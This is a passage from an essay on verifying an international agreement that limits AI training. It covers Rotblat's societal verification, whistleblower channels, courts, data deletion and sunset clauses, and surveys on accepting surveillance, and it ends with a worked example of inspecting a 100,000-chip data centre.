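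The physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1946 that citizens could help detect secret nuclear weapons work, and several American writers developed the idea around 1960. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the project to build the first atomic bomb, revived it after the Cold War and named it societal verification. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that technical methods could verify cuts down to a few per cent of existing arsenals, but could not rule out that a country had kept a few warheads. He wanted every country in a disarmament treaty to give its citizens the right and the legal duty to report violations to an international authority. Lewis Bohn, one of the earlier writers, also proposed making it a crime to withhold such information.

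Rotblat's evidence that people would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons was a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies. Majorities in all six favoured a duty to report them, and at least half of respondents in each said they would do so. Scientists and engineers were more willing (84 per cent) than everyone else (69 per cent), though they made up only about 1.5 per cent of the sample. The question was hypothetical, so respondents did not have to risk a friend's liberty or their own job.

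Rotblat admitted that the idea carried "the stigma of spying on one's colleagues", but thought that national and international law would remove it. East Germany's experience suggests otherwise, since its citizens also had a legal duty to denounce each other and still resented informers. Because Rotblat also worried about hoaxes, he would have ignored anonymous reports, checked the good faith of the person reporting and punished deliberate lies. Wasil and colleagues instead recommend anonymous channels, which protect whistleblowers from retaliation but make it safer to accuse someone maliciously. A reasonable compromise is a channel whose staff know the whistleblower's name but keep it secret.

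A duty to report recreates the informer problem when it covers what people say to each other. A duty to report nuclear warheads has little effect on ordinary conversation because no private citizen may own one. The closest equivalent for AI would require data centre managers and chip dealers to report large unregistered clusters. Under a duty to report banned research, however, anyone who heard a friend mention a banned idea would have to report the friend or break the law, and people who wanted to avoid that choice would stop discussing their work. Making failure to report a crime, as Bohn proposed, would make this worse, as would extending the duty from licensed firms to the whole population. Without a duty to report banned research, though, small groups working on algorithms would be harder to catch.

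Another of Rotblat's proposals is closer to MIRI's plans for monitoring AI researchers. Organisations of scientists would keep a register of their colleagues and note who had changed jobs or stopped publishing. Rotblat thought they could do this without seeming to spy. But scientists who knew about the register might distrust their own colleagues for keeping it, which is in one respect worse than distrusting a foreign official.

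No disarmament treaty has tried Rotblat's scheme. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a Princeton University workshop, notes that negotiators of the treaty banning nuclear weapons did not agree to a proposed Rotblat clause. Independent groups now look for suspicious activity in satellite images and other public sources, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* also recommends analysing social media. An AI agreement that relied on social media posts would collect information on ordinary people, whereas satellite images show sites. The Princeton workshop's organisers warn that most of these independent analysts work in the United States and Western Europe and concentrate on countries that Washington and its allies already suspect. In AI, the same bias could affect researchers from China, many of whom already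 fear being falsely accused.

### Courts, deletion and appeal

Singapore at first relied on ministers' promises to limit the use of contact-tracing data, but Australia soon wrote its limits into law. According to *COVID-19 apps in Singapore and Australia*, a 2020 act made it a serious offence to misuse data from the COVIDSafe app, decrypt it, keep it abroad or require anyone to use the app. The government also guaranteed that it would delete the data when the pandemic ended. Later that year, the official who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies reported that some of them had accidentally collected app data along with other material, but found no evidence that they had decrypted it.

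This is encouraging, but it was an easy test because officials had little reason to want the data. When the government shut the app down in 2022, the health minister said it had found only two cases that ordinary contact tracing had missed. Officials would have far more reason to want records of what people ask AI systems. A strict purpose limit also has a drawback, because it would stop the police from using inspection records to solve a murder.

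Independent courts discourage abuse and can expose it, though often late. A surveillance court recorded the FBI's improper searches for Americans' messages only after agents had made them. China has no independent courts, so an agreement that included it would need a joint tribunal to give Chinese researchers as much protection as American ones. The tribunal would take time to approve searches, and a cheat could exploit the delay.

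Deleting records removes the temptation to reuse them, but governments and companies are often vague about deletion. *A privacy and security analysis of early-deployed COVID-19 contact tracing Android apps* found that 20 of the apps it tested, or 71 per cent, were unclear about how long they kept data. Outsiders also struggle to confirm deletion. Cankaya describes a partial check in which an inspector fills a machine's storage with random data, then quickly requests randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them all in time, it has no room left for anything else. The check takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. It can't show that nobody copied the data to another machine first.

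An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces lawmakers to defend a power in public, which helped end the American phone-records programme. With AI, however, it would also let someone planning to cheat know how long to wait. This risk is greater for a ban that may have to last decades, because training gets cheaper every year. To reduce it, lawmakers could let different powers expire at different times. A register of chips, which does little harm, could run for ten years, while any power to question researchers could lapse after one or two unless renewed.

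People wrongly accused by inspectors need a quick way to clear their names. In Britain, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone showed otherwise. Parliament overturned the convictions in 2024, about 25 years after the first prosecutions. AI inspection would also produce computer evidence that looks conclusive. Cankaya warns that a mismatched hash might come from a cosmic ray striking a chip or from software that mishandled an unusual case. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless job in a thousand, a single site with 3,000 checks a day would have about a thousand false alarms a year.

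A mismatch should therefore prompt a technical investigation before anyone is accused. But if operators can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, inspection won't deter cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on a procedure that always attributes a mismatch to error or malice. He leaves the procedure's details open, though the rights of the accused depend on them.

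### What people say they would accept

*Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic* (Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of about 3,250 people in Britain in the spring of 2020. Around 70 per cent accepted a voluntary tracking app, and more than 60 per cent accepted compulsory tracking that the government could also use to fine people who broke lockdown. More people accepted each scheme if the data would be deleted after six months. With a right to opt out, acceptance of the compulsory scheme rose to nearly 90 per cent. However, the survey offered these safeguards only to people who had just refused, so acceptance could rise but not fall.

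An American experiment with a stronger design found weaker effects. In *Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Zhang, Kreps and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 adults a news article about an imaginary app and randomly varied six of its features. Storing the data on users' phones instead of a central server raised people's stated likelihood of downloading the app by 5.4 percentage points, even though the article said this would make the data harder for health authorities to analyse. The expiry date made no significant difference. On this evidence, people care more about who holds their data than about when the scheme ends.

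Studies of surveillance by intelligence services have found similar results. In *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands* (Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2025), 1,423 Dutch people rated short descriptions of spying operations. They were more willing to accept those that collected data once, targeted a few people and destroyed whatever the investigators did not need. Trust in the intelligence service's competence had a significant independent effect on acceptance, but trust in its oversight did not. In a Pew Research Center (2013) experiment, by contrast, Americans' support for NSA surveillance was 12 points higher among those told that it took place "with court approval".

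The Dutch participants also found information from an informant as acceptable as information from an internet search, and more acceptable than wiretapping or hacking. This is almost the reverse of what the history of informers would suggest. But they were judging a single operation against a threat such as terrorism, and the informant was not reporting on them. Their ratings are a poor guide to what happens when a state recruits informers for years, and they suggest that a government that chose its methods by opinion poll could pick one of the most harmful.

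*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of online age checks, warns that surveys of this kind may measure attitudes rather than behaviour, and that people may trust a technology that doesn't deserve it. Britain illustrates the first problem. By late October 2020, downloads of the official app had reached only half the number needed to control the virus, according to Lewandowsky and colleagues. Acceptance also changes over time and with what people learn. In Germany, *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* found that acceptance of privacy-invading measures tended to fall over four survey waves in 2020. *Authoritarian surveillance and public support for digital governance solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) reports survey experiments in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia, in which people who became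 aware of how governments could misuse digital tools supported those tools less. None of these studies measured whether people trusted each other less, either at the time or years later.

### One inspection, from notice to deletion

The safeguards could be combined at, for example, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips whose operator answers customers' questions and trains models below an agreed limit. At $31,000 a chip, the hardware is worth about $3.1 billion. Cankaya thinks verification equipment should cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth, so the budget here would be under $310 million and ideally under $31 million.

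Before the first visit, the government publishes the rules, tests and penalties, and the operator gives every employee a copy. Engineers install the network devices, which send hashes to the inspectorate. Cameras cover the entrances and machine halls but not the offices. The operator keeps a log of computing jobs like the one Dean and Larsen propose, with code numbers in place of researchers' names. An independent judge holds the key that matches the numbers to the names.

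The inspectorate gives 48 hours' notice of a routine visit. The operator can't alter past work in that time, because the inspectors already have the hashes. It could remove undeclared chips, so inspectors also make a few surprise visits a year, solely to count machines and check seals. On a routine visit, two named inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the register. They then interview 20 randomly chosen employees about the equipment, and each employee may bring a colleague or a lawyer.

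Suppose computers in the sealed room rerun 3,000 randomly chosen jobs, and all but two match. Engineers find that the operator logged the wrong software version for one, and it matches on the second attempt. The other remains unexplained, so the inspectors ask the judge for permission to test jobs that ran on the same machines that week. If those jobs reveal a forbidden training run, the inspectorate brings a case against the company. The judge releases a researcher's name only if evidence shows that the researcher knowingly broke the rules. The researcher then sees the evidence and can call an independent expert.

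A company that cheated carefully could still escape detection. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error in a company's account of its computing to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. For 100,000 chips, that leaves 6,000 unaccounted for, which could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. An error of that size might not matter for a plan that only slows the industry down, but it would be far too large for MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. To close the gap, inspectors would need the hashes and reruns, which engineers have yet to build at scale.

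After the visit, the inspectorate publishes the number of jobs it tested, the mismatches and their causes. The operator may remove trade secrets from the report but can't change the verdict. Inspectors destroy their interview notes after a year unless there is an open case. The operator deletes customers' conversations after 90 days, and technicians wipe the sealed room's computers before any computer leaves the building. Because of these deletions, if inspectors later discover a new way of hiding a training run, they won't be able to look for it in last year's data.
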